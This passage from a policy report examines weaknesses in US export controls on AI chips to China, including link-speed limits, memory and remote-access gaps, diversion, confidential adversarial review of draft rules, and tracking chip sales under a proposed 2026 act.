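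The test uses only three cases, all from one country's rules, and the choice of cases affects the result. Adding the later controls on high-bandwidth memory as a fourth case would give a second gap that sorting by stage would have shown, because no measure covered memory or packaging in 2022. The test also leaves out gaps that nobody has found yet. A fairer test would sort the measures in force now, including the rule of November 2026, and wait to see which gaps appear.

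### Finding faults in a full category

Finding a badly chosen limit requires examining the rule itself. One way is adversarial review, in which people outside the drafting team look for the most useful thing a draft would still allow. For the October 2022 limits, officials could have asked chip engineers to design the best AI chip that needed no licence. The engineers would have seen that a chip was exempt if it fell below either the calculating-speed limit or the link-speed limit, and that slowing the links would reduce its usefulness to a buyer much less than cutting its calculating speed by two-thirds.

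The same review could have found the remote access gap by asking how a Chinese company might lawfully train a large model without importing chips. It would be less useful for diversion, where people break the rule.

Public comments are a poor substitute for a confidential review by independent engineers. BIS puts rules like those of October 2022 and November 2026 into effect before the comment period ends. This prevents buyers from stockpiling chips, but outsiders then look for faults only after the limits apply. The companies that understand the chips best also have an interest in weak rules, and Foster's account of Nvidia suggests that an industry's public position may differ from what its engineers think. A confidential review would avoid both problems, although BIS would have to find people with the right knowledge and no stake in the result.

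The rule of November 2026 would be a good candidate. Its cut-off is a combined score of 12,000,000, which counts calculating speed but ignores memory bandwidth, much as the 2023 revision did. The rule also adds up the compute of linked data centers, so the total depends heavily on when two data centers count as linked. Morrison Foerster identifies the cut-off and the method of adding up as key issues for companies to comment on.

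Tracking which chips reach China is another way to test a limit. Suppose Chinese companies bought 10,000 A100s in the quarter before the controls and 10,000 A800s in the quarter after. An official who counted only restricted chips would see sales fall to zero and think the rule had worked, but the total score of the chips sold would stay at about 50 million. Comparing the number of chips sold to other countries with the number installed there could also reveal diversion, although rough estimates would miss small amounts.

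The China AI Power Report Act, introduced in Congress in August 2026, would require this kind of tracking through a yearly assessment of China's chips, data centers and computing capacity, and of attempts to evade export controls, as IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports. The first assessment would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the reports would continue for three years. Nvidia had the A800 on the market within weeks, so quarterly sales figures would give better early warning than annual reports.
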